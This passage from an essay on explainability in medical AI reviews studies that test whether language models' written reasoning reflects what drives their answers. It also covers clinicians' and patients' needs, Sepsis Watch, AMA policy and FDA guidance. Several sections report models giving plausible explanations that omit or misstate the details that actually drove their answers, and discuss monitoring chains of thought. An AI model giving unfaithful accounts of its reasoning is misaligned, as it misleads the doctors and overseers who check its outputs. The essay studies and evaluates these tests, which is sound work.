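The edits barely changed accuracy. The median change was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an accuracy score, but the answers were often stable too. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping a decisive word changed at most about 1% of its answers. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning first, and they typically did just as well.

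Xu and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. However, the models could still see the original question and continue reasoning after the edit, so they could have undone its effect. Most were also fairly small, and they may have been able to answer many exam questions from memory. A model that needs its written steps to solve a harder problem might behave differently.

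In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical image models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions that doctors had written about radiology images. They used another language model to change exactly one clinical detail in each chain of thought, for example from an enlarged heart to a normal one, so that the text implied a different answer. They then replaced each model's own reasoning with the edited text and made the model answer immediately, which left it no chance to correct the change.

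LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of the eligible cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the clinical detail and not just the wording. When the same edited text appeared in the prompt as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time. That version of the test alone would suggest that LLaVA-Med mostly ignored its reasoning.

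The answers followed some details much more closely than others. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med followed it 86.0% of the time and MedGemma 74.3%. When the edit swapped left and right, the rates were 17.2% and 47.4%, though from only 29 and 38 cases. A doctor should therefore be especially careful about taking a correct "left" in the rationale as evidence that the model's answer depended on the side, since confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

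Even a perfect score on this test would show only that the answer depended on the text, not what in the image had produced the text. A network could output "the heart is enlarged" because of a pacemaker in the image, and then base its answer on that sentence. The text can also lead a model to the wrong answer. LLaVA-Med was right on only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions to begin with, not much better than chance.

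### Changing the patient

A third approach compares the details a model cites in its explanations with those that affect its answers. Researchers remove or change one detail about the patient, measure how much the answers shift, and check how often the model's explanations cite that detail. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 30 MedQA questions about hypothetical patients.

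One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed during cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure was 88/55 and her pulse was 55. At the hospital she was alert and oriented, insisted that she wasn't underweight, and refused more intravenous fluid and later her meals. The answer choices for the best long-term treatment are cognitive behavioural therapy, inpatient psychiatric therapy, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

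Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce versions of the question with one detail missing. They collected 50 responses to each version, since a model may answer the same question differently each time, and measured the effect of removing a detail as

D = Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)]

Here, p(y) is the share of responses giving option y for the original question, and p′(y) is the share after the removal. D is 0 if the shares stay the same. With two options and natural logarithms, a shift from 50–50 to about 68–32 gives a D of 0.07, and a shift to about 88–12 gives 0.32. Because 50 responses are a small sample, the researchers estimated the shares with a statistical model that pools information from similar details in other questions.

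| Detail | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: explanations citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answer more than any other detail in the question, but the explanations never cited it. They always cited the vital signs, which mattered much less. Mental status may be a good basis for choosing between inpatient treatment and outpatient therapy. But a doctor who relied on the explanation would check the blood pressure and wouldn't know that the answer depended more on the patient being alert.

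Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between how much each detail affects a model's answers and how often its explanations cite that detail, so 1 is a perfect match. For the three details in the table, Claude's correlation is close to −1. Across all the details in the question, they estimate it at −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. GPT-4o's score of 0.13 means little here because removing any of the three details hardly changed its answers, so there was little effect for an explanation to report.

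Across all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, but these results are no evidence that better models give more faithful explanations.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler version with six models and 150 MedQA questions. They asked each model to cite clinical concepts, then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

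In Bolla and colleagues' example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the expected finding. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features didn't, so the researchers classify the facial features as a rationalisation. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature can support an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose the heart defect adds 3 points to a score, the facial features add 2, and the model gives this answer at 3 points or more. Removing the facial features then leaves the answer unchanged, even though they supported it. Matton and colleagues' method is better at detecting such contributions because it measures shifts across many responses.

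The simpler test can also make a reason look more important than it was. GPT-4o-mini's answer changed when the program removed "DiGeorge syndrome", although the case as printed never mentions that diagnosis. The answer also changed in one of three rewordings that kept all the clinical facts. Some answers were evidently unstable, and an unstable answer may change no matter what a researcher removes. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, which probably explains part of the study's finding that cited concepts mattered more for wrong answers (39.8%) than for correct ones (21.2%).

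Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the passages that models had quoted in their reasoning, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The researchers suggest that the removals helped more often than they harmed, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to start with.

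Changing a detail in a question can reveal more than deleting it, because a model that processes the question carefully should include the new detail in its reasoning. Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning still referred to acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same.

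Xu and colleagues edited medical questions by changing patients' age or sex, reversing statements such as "reports fever", and swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". Across 11 models with publicly available weights, the reasoning didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so many of the unchanged answers were acceptable. A model might also take a detail into account but not mention it because it makes no difference to the answer. The clearer failures are the roughly 17% of cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Some of these new answers were dangerous. In one case, a patient with signs resembling sepsis was reclassified as non-urgent after a change of age or sex.

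### Using reasons that may not be faithful

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't describe the computation, because a doctor can check its claims. In the preeclampsia example, a doctor can confirm that the patient is pregnant and has high blood pressure, and that together these suggest preeclampsia. The case for asking about visual disturbances is then sound, however the model arrived at it. Mathematicians similarly accept a proof without needing to know how its author thought of it. A heat map contains no medical claim that a doctor could check this way.

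The comparison with proofs is limited because one more finding can overturn a diagnosis but not the conclusion of a valid proof. Every statement about the cheerleader in the explanations could be true, and a doctor who checked them all would still not learn about the detail that most influenced the model. Some rationales are also too vague to check, such as "the overall appearance suggests cancer".

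Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between decorative reasoning, which doesn't drive the answer, and unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what does. They allow that decorative reasoning may help a reader check the answer, and their results don't show that it misleads anyone. Barez and colleagues consider reasoning that hides the influence of a hint actively misleading, but think reasoning that omits a shortcut may still be useful once someone has validated it.

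Written reasons also let a doctor ask follow-up questions. If a model recommends a scan because of a patient's fever, the doctor can ask whether it would still recommend the scan without the fever. The reply is another self-report and, unlike MYCIN's answers, may be unfaithful. A safer check is to remove the fever from the case and ask again in a new conversation, preferably several times. This is a small version of Matton and colleagues' test and requires no access to the model's weights.

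Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but testing them separately before treating them as explanations. For monitoring, what a chain of thought mentions is more informative than what it omits. If a chest X-ray model writes about the letters at the edge of the image, its developers know to check whether it relies on them. But a model that writes only about the lungs may still be using the letters, so a hospital would need other tests before assuming it will work on X-rays from a different machine.

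## What clinicians want explanations for

Whether an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what a doctor wants it for. A doctor can check whether the stated reasons make medical sense even if they are unfaithful, but a doctor who suspects that a laboratory error triggered an alert needs to know what actually raised the score. Clinicians want explanations for at least six purposes, and no single kind of explanation serves them all.

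| Purpose | What would help | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Check an output against one's own judgement | The findings that raised or lowered this patient's score | Yes |
| Settle a disagreement with the model | The same findings, the model's error rates, and what the model didn't know | Yes |
| Know when the model is out of its depth | A certainty score, missing inputs, and a description of the training patients | It needn't explain the output, but the certainty score must be reliable |
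| Choose an action | What has changed in the patient, and what treatment can alter | It must be true of the patient, not just of the model |
| Justify a decision to patients and colleagues | Medical reasons that the listener can follow | Only if the clinician presents them as the model's reasons |
| Answer for the decision later | A record of what the clinician knew, and evidence that the model works | Disputed |

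### Two unexpected alerts

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in specialist training. The researchers wanted to know what clinicians expected from a model before the hospital introduced one, so they asked each person to imagine an alert.

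In the intensive care version, a model repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next few minutes. It sounds an alarm for a patient the clinician had not considered at risk. In the emergency version, a model uses information from the first assessment to rank arriving patients by urgency. It puts a patient who looks generally well in a high-risk category.

The clinicians mostly asked which variables accounted for the score and how certain the model was. Those in intensive care also wanted to see the changes in the patient over time that had led to the prediction. They were less interested in seeing similar past patients, a popular type of explanation among researchers, because they wouldn't have time to study them.

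The ten interviewees were reacting to a description, and most already knew a fair amount about machine learning. Their interviews are good evidence of what such clinicians expect to need, but people can be wrong about what will help them, and experiments on actual decisions have had some surprising results.

### Checking an alert and settling a disagreement

A junior clinician in Toronto said that doctors could still use a score without an explanation, but would give it less weight than one they understood. Knowing the main variables lets clinicians compare the basis for the score with their own reasoning. In a busy emergency department, it also helps them decide which part of the patient's condition to look at first. The clinicians wanted to know the main variables both for the individual patient and for patients in general. These can differ a lot, since age might be the most important variable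 across a hospital but have little effect on one patient's score.

Shapley values and similar attributions produce lists of this kind. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed these lists to 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, whose fields included general practice, surgery, radiology and cancer care. The study used a made-up example to compare the lists with two alternatives. One was a counterfactual, the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction. The other was a transparent model made of short, weighted rules.

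The interviewees clearly preferred the list of scores because they could take it in at a glance, but its simplicity made some of them suspicious. One found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether things were really that simple. Their suspicion was reasonable. In the earlier example of two models with identical Shapley values, discarding one finding as a laboratory error lowered the predicted risk much more in one model than in the other. A doctor who wants to discard a finding therefore has to rerun the model without it.

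That is a counterfactual, although the doctor chooses the change. The interviewees found counterfactuals slower to read but more informative. One objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient, and wondered why anyone should look at that patient when there are endless others. The objection is a good one when software picks the change, but has much less force when the doctor has a particular doubt, such as whether the potassium result is wrong.

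Clinicians need explanations more urgently when a model disagrees with them or with protocol. A senior emergency clinician in Toronto said that staff would be nervous if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who calls a doctor's position "rationally irresolvable" when a black box contradicts the doctor's diagnosis.

This is too strong if the doctor knows the model's error rates. Suppose she puts the chance of pneumonia at 5%, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags the patient. The model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so the alarm makes the odds eight times higher:

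(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.80 / 0.10) = 0.42

Odds of 0.42 are a probability of about 30%. The doctor can combine her own judgment with the model's output rather than choose between them. She can conclude that pneumonia is more likely than she thought, though still less likely than not, and order another test.

However, the calculation assumes that the model's error rates also apply to patients who look to her like this one. If the alarm came from the fever and cough she has already considered, she would be counting them twice, and 30% would be too high. If it came from a laboratory value she knows is wrong, she should probably stay at 5%. But it might also have come from something she overlooked. The error rates alone can't distinguish these cases, but a faithful list of the findings behind the score might. I think this is the best practical argument for explaining individual outputs to doctors.

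### Knowing when the model is out of its depth

The Toronto clinicians were willing to accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they could see why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, disclosing such limits makes a model more trustworthy to clinicians, who know that medicine is too complicated for perfect predictions.

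The clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Some suggested that the software should report a result only when the model was very certain, because frequent alarms wear staff down until they stop responding. This would reduce the number of alarms, but the model may be least certain about patients with rare or confusing conditions, and staff could mistake the absence of a result for a reassuring one.

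A certainty score also has to measure more than the predicted risk. A model might give two patients the same 50% risk of cardiac arrest, even though its training data contains thousands of patients similar to the first, half of whom had an arrest, and none similar to the second. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data, which can come from missing measurements or a difficult case, from uncertainty about the model itself. A doctor can sometimes reduce uncertainty in the data by ordering a test, while uncertainty about the model is a reason to give its output less weight.

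Background information about the model is useful for the same purpose. About half of the Dutch interviewees brought up the training data, the sample size or the way developers had tested the model, though Röber and colleagues hadn't asked about these things. The researchers also cite a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, in which pathologists who used an AI tool for prostate cancer wanted to know how conservative or liberal its decisions were. If a tool calls every doubtful sample cancer, its results need a different kind of check than if it calls only the obvious ones cancer. The company can put all of this information on a single page without explaining any individual output.

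A more recent set of interviews suggests that few people want to see a model's inner workings. For *Beyond the algorithm*, Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) interviewed 13 AI developers, clinicians and patient representatives, mostly from a European cancer-imaging project. The interviewees wanted to know the criteria behind a decision and to trace how the software had reached it. One engineer said that if he were a doctor, he would rather have a confidence interval than see how the model worked. Another wanted explanations because software had often been right for the wrong reasons. An academic radiologist proposed that radiology departments employ engineers who could examine the code when something seemed odd.

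That last suggestion is sensible because it lets a hospital benefit from interpretability without requiring every doctor to learn how networks work. It wouldn't help a doctor much when treating a single patient in the middle of the night, but it could help a department find out why its model keeps failing on a certain scanner.

Clinicians and technical staff may also have different priorities. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a study of opinions on testing AI for cancer imaging, in which technical staff valued traceability and transparency most, while clinicians valued explainability most. I wouldn't read much into the contrast, because people use these words loosely.

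### Choosing an action and defending it

Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that an explanation should point to a next step, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or starting treatment. Even an accurate explanation can make no difference to what a clinician does, as in their example of a model that highlights a patient's age when the follow-up would be the same at any age. An alert about a patient already on the way to surgery may be equally useless.

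A patient's trajectory helps clinicians see what problem to look for better than a list of static values does. "Blood pressure has been falling for an hour" suggests a new problem, whereas "low blood pressure" might be normal for that patient. Examples of past patients can also help if there is time to consider them. Some Toronto clinicians were curious about what doctors had done for similar patients and how those patients had fared, and thought such examples would be valuable for diagnosis. But it is hard to decide which patients are similar, because patients may reach the same outcome by very different routes.

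The reasons for a score are a poor guide to treatment. A counterfactual might show that the predicted risk would fall if a certain value were lower, but lowering that value wouldn't necessarily help the patient. Some of the Dutch interviewees' comments raised this problem. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death is an extreme case, since asthma itself doesn't reduce that risk.

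The clinicians Tonekaboni et al. interviewed also saw explainability largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. For this, all ten wanted to know which medically relevant features the model had used, and they wanted those features to agree with established practice.

This purpose can conflict with checking the model. A network that makes a prediction from dozens of faint patterns in the retina may have a faithful explanation that no colleague would accept as a medical reason. Colleagues would more readily accept a plausible but unfaithful one, so Lipton's warning about developers who adjust explanations to satisfy users applies here too. Röber and colleagues also worry that a simple explanation that matches what the user already expects may increase confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

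### A sepsis tool that gave no reasons

Clinicians can accept a tool that does not explain its individual outputs in any of these ways. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) describe how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system they had helped to build and evaluate. Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can make organs fail, and is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States.

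The model uses a patient's medical history, vital signs and laboratory results to output a new risk score every hour. A specially trained nurse monitors the scores on an iPad. When a patient's score exceeds 60%, or the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, the nurse phones the emergency physician in charge. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then uses the app to make sure nobody misses a step of the treatment.

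The team had several reasons for not trying to explain the scores. US regulations promote the same standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing why a score was high would rarely change the treatment. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, and doctors don't fully understand how sepsis develops. The team also doubted that users could reliably follow how the network's inputs led to its outputs.

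Instead, the team tried to earn the staff's confidence in other ways. This wasn't easy, because an earlier warning system had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. For the new system, they:

- trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with other methods of predicting sepsis;
- presented individual cases at staff meetings, including the model's failures;
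- let four clinical experts try it during a three-month silent period before the launch;
- had nurses phone the physicians, so that physicians wouldn't face another stream of pop-ups;
- set up a committee of doctors, nurses and managers that met every month to deal with complaints;
- registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve.

They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled partly on medicine labels. It lists the model's purpose and its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.94 on patients from a later period. It warns against using the model in intensive care without further tests, and states that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for a high score. The Dutch clinicians asked for this kind of background information.

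An anthropologist with separate funding interviewed hospital staff and watched them work. Staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but they adjusted as they gained experience. The nurses also began, without anyone having planned it, to read through the patient's record before phoning a physician, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. The physician therefore got reasons from the nurse and the record rather than from the model.

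Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions have to be explainable but a model's outputs don't, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a lot of work. The Toronto interviews partly support this. Clinicians there said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients, a track record that no explanation can replace.

But the case has limits. The people who reported the tool's success had built it, and they didn't yet have results on whether patients did better. Only about 20 in 100 patients flagged at the 60% threshold were true positives. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the figure would be at least 60, so a doctor who took the score at face value would have been badly misled. False alarms did limited damage because a physician reviewed each patient before treatment. A model that recommended one cancer drug over another,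 or sent a patient home, would be a harder test, because the reasons for its recommendation could change the treatment and a nurse might not find them in the record.

### Answering for a decision

Acceptance by staff doesn't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. One clinician interviewed by Röber and colleagues pointed out that trust and responsibility are different, and asked how, even if you trust a device, you "feel okay with that responsibility when it's not your own thought". A radiologist in Cano Abadía and Goisauf's interviews said they would rather risk being wrong as a human than delegate responsibility to software.

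These remarks rest on an argument with three premises. Clinicians must answer for their decisions. Nobody can fairly be asked to answer for a judgement they had no means of assessing. And a clinician can't assess a black box's judgement about a patient, because its reasons are hidden. If all three are true, a hospital treats clinicians unfairly when it expects them to act on unexplained outputs and then take the blame.

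Blackman and Veerapen quote a legal example in which a patient is harmed after a doctor follows a model's advice, and sues. The doctor argues that the advice seemed reasonable. The patient's lawyer replies that the injury proves it wasn't, and the doctor can't respond, because nobody knows what the advice was based on. A doctor who rejected the advice may have a similar problem, because the model gave no reasoning to criticise. Others they quote fear that doctors will practise defensively and follow the model to avoid questions.

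Critics usually dispute the third premise. Doctors already answer for decisions based on tests they can't explain. Sendak and colleagues note that most doctors know the sensitivity and specificity of a blood test, but not exactly how the laboratory produces the result. They rely on specialists and regulators to make sure the test works. Three of the eight Dutch interviewees who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved. They compared such devices to laboratory equipment, which doctors trust without knowing when it was last calibrated. On this view, a doctor can assess a model by its record without reconstructing its reasoning.

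Another common comparison is with MRI scanners, whose physics few doctors could explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject it because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics, even if the doctors who read their reports don't. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors still use them responsibly by weighing them against everything else they know about a patient.

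I find both comparisons only partly convincing. A guideline usually specifies which patients it applies to, so a doctor can notice that an elderly patient with kidney disease doesn't fit. A black box's output comes with no such conditions unless the developers supply them. A blood test normally measures one thing, and the doctor knows what it is. A risk score combines many findings, perhaps including some the doctor has already considered, which causes the double counting described above. The reply does show that doctors can use a tool responsibly without understanding its mechanism, but not that they can do so without knowing what information went into the result.

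Blackman and Veerapen argue that legal liability depends on whether the doctor's decision process was reasonable and met the standard of care (what a competent professional would have done). A good decision can have a bad outcome, so an injury doesn't prove negligence. A doctor can also consult a model without agreeing with it, and can defend the decision by pointing to the whole clinical picture, including evidence of the model's performance. A doctor could give this answer to the patient's lawyer in the example above, provided they really did consider the rest of the picture. It is less reassuring for a doctor who had little evidence besides the model's output.

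Explanations could even make a doctor's legal position worse. One author in their review asks us to imagine two patients harmed by the same faulty output, one from an interpretable model and the other not. If the doctor seems more accountable when the model was interpretable, then interpretability matters to accountability. I think the doctor often would be, because an explanation that showed the error would have been a warning. Another author suggests that following a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons to depart from it were sufficiently obvious to a professional. A clear explanation makes such reasons more obvious, so doctors who want explanations as protection may also have to account for ignoring them.

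A court would probably need other evidence as well. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who expects expert witnesses to ask for the training data, test results and regulatory documents rather than an automatically generated explanation, because they have to establish whether the product was defective and whether its manufacturer took reasonable care. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite interviews and surveys from radiology in which responsibility comes up repeatedly. Swedish breast radiologists, for example, were broadly positive about AI but unsure who would be liable when it contributes to a decision.

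### What the American Medical Association asks for

Delegates of the American Medical Association, a professional body for US physicians, adopted a policy in June 2025 that calls for clinical AI tools to be explainable and to come with data on safety and efficacy, according to the association's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (2025). A tool counts as explainable if it explains its outputs in a way that physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on.

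The policy has some sensible safeguards. An independent third party, such as a regulator or medical society, should determine whether an algorithm is explainable, so that buyers don't have to rely on the developer's word. Explainability shouldn't replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. Companies deserve some protection for their intellectual property, but this shouldn't outweigh the need for an explanation.

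But the definition, at least as the AMA summarises it, covers whether physicians can use an explanation, not whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A language model could meet it with a fluent but inaccurate account of its reasoning. The independent reviewers could choose to test for faithfulness, as researchers do by planting hints and altering patient details.

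The report behind the policy argues that unexplainable algorithms remove the clinician's training and expertise from the decision. Physicians may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or being able to judge its accuracy. This danger is real, but Sepsis Watch shows that it can be avoided. Nurses and physicians at Duke used their expertise on every alert because the team had designed the work around them.

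The AMA returned to the subject at its 2026 annual meeting, as Physicians Practice reported in *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (June 2026). Under one of the new policies, the AMA will work with medical societies, regulators and developers on standards for the validation, transparency, explainability and evidence attribution of decision-support tools. The AMA can't impose these standards on companies, so their effect will depend on whether regulators and hospitals adopt them.

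### When US law asks for a reviewable basis

US law doesn't require medical AI in general to be explainable, but the exemption from device regulation mentioned earlier gives companies an incentive to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the FDA interprets it in guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

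1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The exemption's first condition excludes every model that analyses X-rays, scans or skin photographs. CheXNet would be a device if a company sold it for diagnosis, however good its heatmaps were. Since radiology accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, the exemption does not apply to most products in this field. It matters more for software that works on records, such as a tool that suggests treatments from a patient's diagnosis and laboratory results.

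For these tools, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs and their quality, and how the developers built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should include relevant information about the individual patient and point out unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

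Most of this is information about the tool and its inputs, not about what the model computed. The developer can describe the method at the level of a "general approach", and the FDA's examples include AI techniques, expert panels and statistical models. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the previous version, from 2022, called for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, which developers of machine-learning tools might have found hard to give. A developer could now argue that good documentation lets clinicians review the basis for a black box's recommendations. It is unclear whether the FDA would agree in a particular case, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

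The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it considers worse in urgent situations. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

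One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the rules would apply. As Covington points out, the 2026 revision moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth but didn't define "time-critical", so companies still have to guess which predictions count.

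Under the guidance, the cardiac arrest alert in the Toronto interviews would clearly be regulated as a device. Sepsis Watch, which estimates the chance of sepsis within four hours, probably would be too. This fits what the Toronto clinicians said about having no time to study similar patients. When a clinician can't review the basis for an alert in time, US law relies on the FDA to review the device. The guidance doesn't settle who is liable if the alert is wrong.

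## What patients want explanations for

Patients seldom see a model's output. They usually hear a diagnosis or recommendation from a doctor, who may not mention that software contributed to it. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, clinicians were unsure whether their patients would want explanations from the software. Most said that patients don't normally see or help interpret the recording, and one had found that explaining things usually made patients more anxious. Overall, they thought patients wanted accurate software and a clinician who takes responsibility for the outcome.

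Researchers have also asked patients and members of the public directly, and the answers seem to conflict. Large majorities in Britain chose a highly accurate system that gave no explanations, while people in Denmark gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance. The conflict comes partly from the options the researchers offered.

### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question before voting. In February 2019, one jury in Manchester and another in Coventry considered whether AI systems should give explanations even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted and why. The organisers picked them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population and paid each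 £500 for five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and met in small groups to discuss four possible uses of AI.

For each use, they chose between three systems:

- System A, an expert system, was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert. People could know which variables mattered, but not how.
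- System C, a deep learning model, was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (full explanation) | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Chose B (partial explanation) | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Chose C (most accurate) | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important for the individual | 28% | 36% | 67% | 72% |

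More than a third of the jurors thought a kidney patient should get an explanation, yet all but three chose the system that gave none. Some jurors evidently valued explanations but wouldn't accept a less accurate match to get one. One group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

In the stroke case, jurors mostly argued that accuracy saves lives, and that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke anyway. In the kidney case, they worried about rejected and wasted organs. The few who voted for system B thought that an explanation might help patients prevent a second stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. Jurors gave similar reasons for wanting explanations in recruitment, where a rejected applicant could use feedback to do better next time, while a patient in the middle of a stroke has much less use for it.

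Explanations also seemed more important to jurors when they distrusted the data. They expected records of past hiring and policing to contain human prejudice, and thought an explainable system would make that prejudice easier to find and challenge. They had few such concerns about medical data, though some noticed that patients must be fairly healthy to receive a kidney transplant, so the data would contain little about sicker patients who might also benefit. Questions about who would be responsible for a wrong decision came up only in the medical cases.

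The contrast between medicine and other fields may partly reflect the evidence jurors heard. In the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but in the other two they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts rather than job applicants or suspects. The organisers also chose accuracy levels to make the choice between accuracy and explanation clear, whether or not real systems perform that way. Kidney matching relies largely on records, and simple models often predict as well as complex ones from such data. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases there may be no need to choose.

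### How a survey turns choices into weights

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint survey of 1,027 Danish adults, a method that infers what people value from their choices between hypothetical options. Two focus groups helped the researchers choose six attributes of a medical AI system, such as how well it performs and who is responsible for the final decision. On each of 12 screens, respondents saw three hypothetical systems and chose one or none. One system might outperform doctors but explain nothing, while another performed only as well as a doctor but was just as easy to explain.

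A statistical program then looks for the numbers that best account for all these choices. It gives each level of each attribute a number, called a part-worth, and adds up a system's part-worths to get its total, U. In the usual model, the chance that someone prefers system X to system Y is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_X − U_Y)))

The formula that turns CheXNet's score into a probability can also turn the difference between two systems' totals into the share of people expected to prefer one over the other. A system that is as explainable as a doctor (1.106) and performs equally well (−0.319) has a total of 0.787. A system with no explanation (−0.836) that performs significantly better than a doctor (0.267) has a total of −0.569. If the two are otherwise the same, about 80% of people should prefer the explainable one. This figure is approximate because the part-worths are averages over people with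 different preferences.

An attribute's weight is normally the distance between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those distances across all attributes. For explanation, the distance is 1.106 + 0.836 = 1.942. The six distances add up to 7.898, so explanation has 24.6% of the weight.

| Attribute | Best level | Worst level | Distance | Share of total | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
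| Responsibility | Physician (1.900) | AI system (−1.900) | 3.800 | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Explanation | Like a physician's (1.106) | None (−0.836) | 1.942 | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for it (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | Equally good (−0.319) | 0.586 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment (−0.123) | 0.246 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
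| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.060) | All diseases (−0.060) | 0.120 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The published weights are slightly different. All six match the part-worth of the best level divided by the sum of the six best part-worths, which for explanation is 1.106 / 4.058 = 27.3%. This method ignores how strongly people dislike the worst level. It slightly overstates the importance of explanation and slightly understates that of performance, but the order stays the same.

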